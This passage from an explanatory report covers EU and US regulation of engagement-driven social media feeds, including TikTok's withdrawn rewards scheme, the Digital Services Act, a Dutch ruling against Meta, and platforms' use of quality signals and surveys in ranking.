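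The EU stopped one engagement scheme quickly. In April 2024, TikTok launched an app in France and Spain that let users earn rewards, such as gift cards, by watching and liking videos. The Commission threatened to suspend the rewards, TikTok withdrew them within days, and by August it had made a binding promise not to bring them back in the EU. The scheme was new and a tiny part of TikTok's business, so TikTok lost very little by giving it up.

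Regulators have had less success with the ranking itself. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, but they can keep the personalized one as the default. In October 2025, a Dutch court ruled that Meta had made the non-profiled feed too hard to find and turned it off automatically too soon, and ordered the company to respect users' choices. California and New York went further in 2024 with laws that restrict personalized feeds for children unless a parent agrees.

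Companies have more often changed their rankings for their own reasons. Five of the seven platforms at Cunningham and colleagues' workshop used surveys about particular posts, and most large platforms give weight to quality as well as engagement. Participants believed that many of these measures bring users back more often in the long run, although platforms also use them to satisfy advertisers and regulators. A feed that ranks by quality and survey answers may be much better for its users than one that ranks by clicks. But if the company chooses the weights to maximize return visits, it still sets no point at which a user has seen enough.
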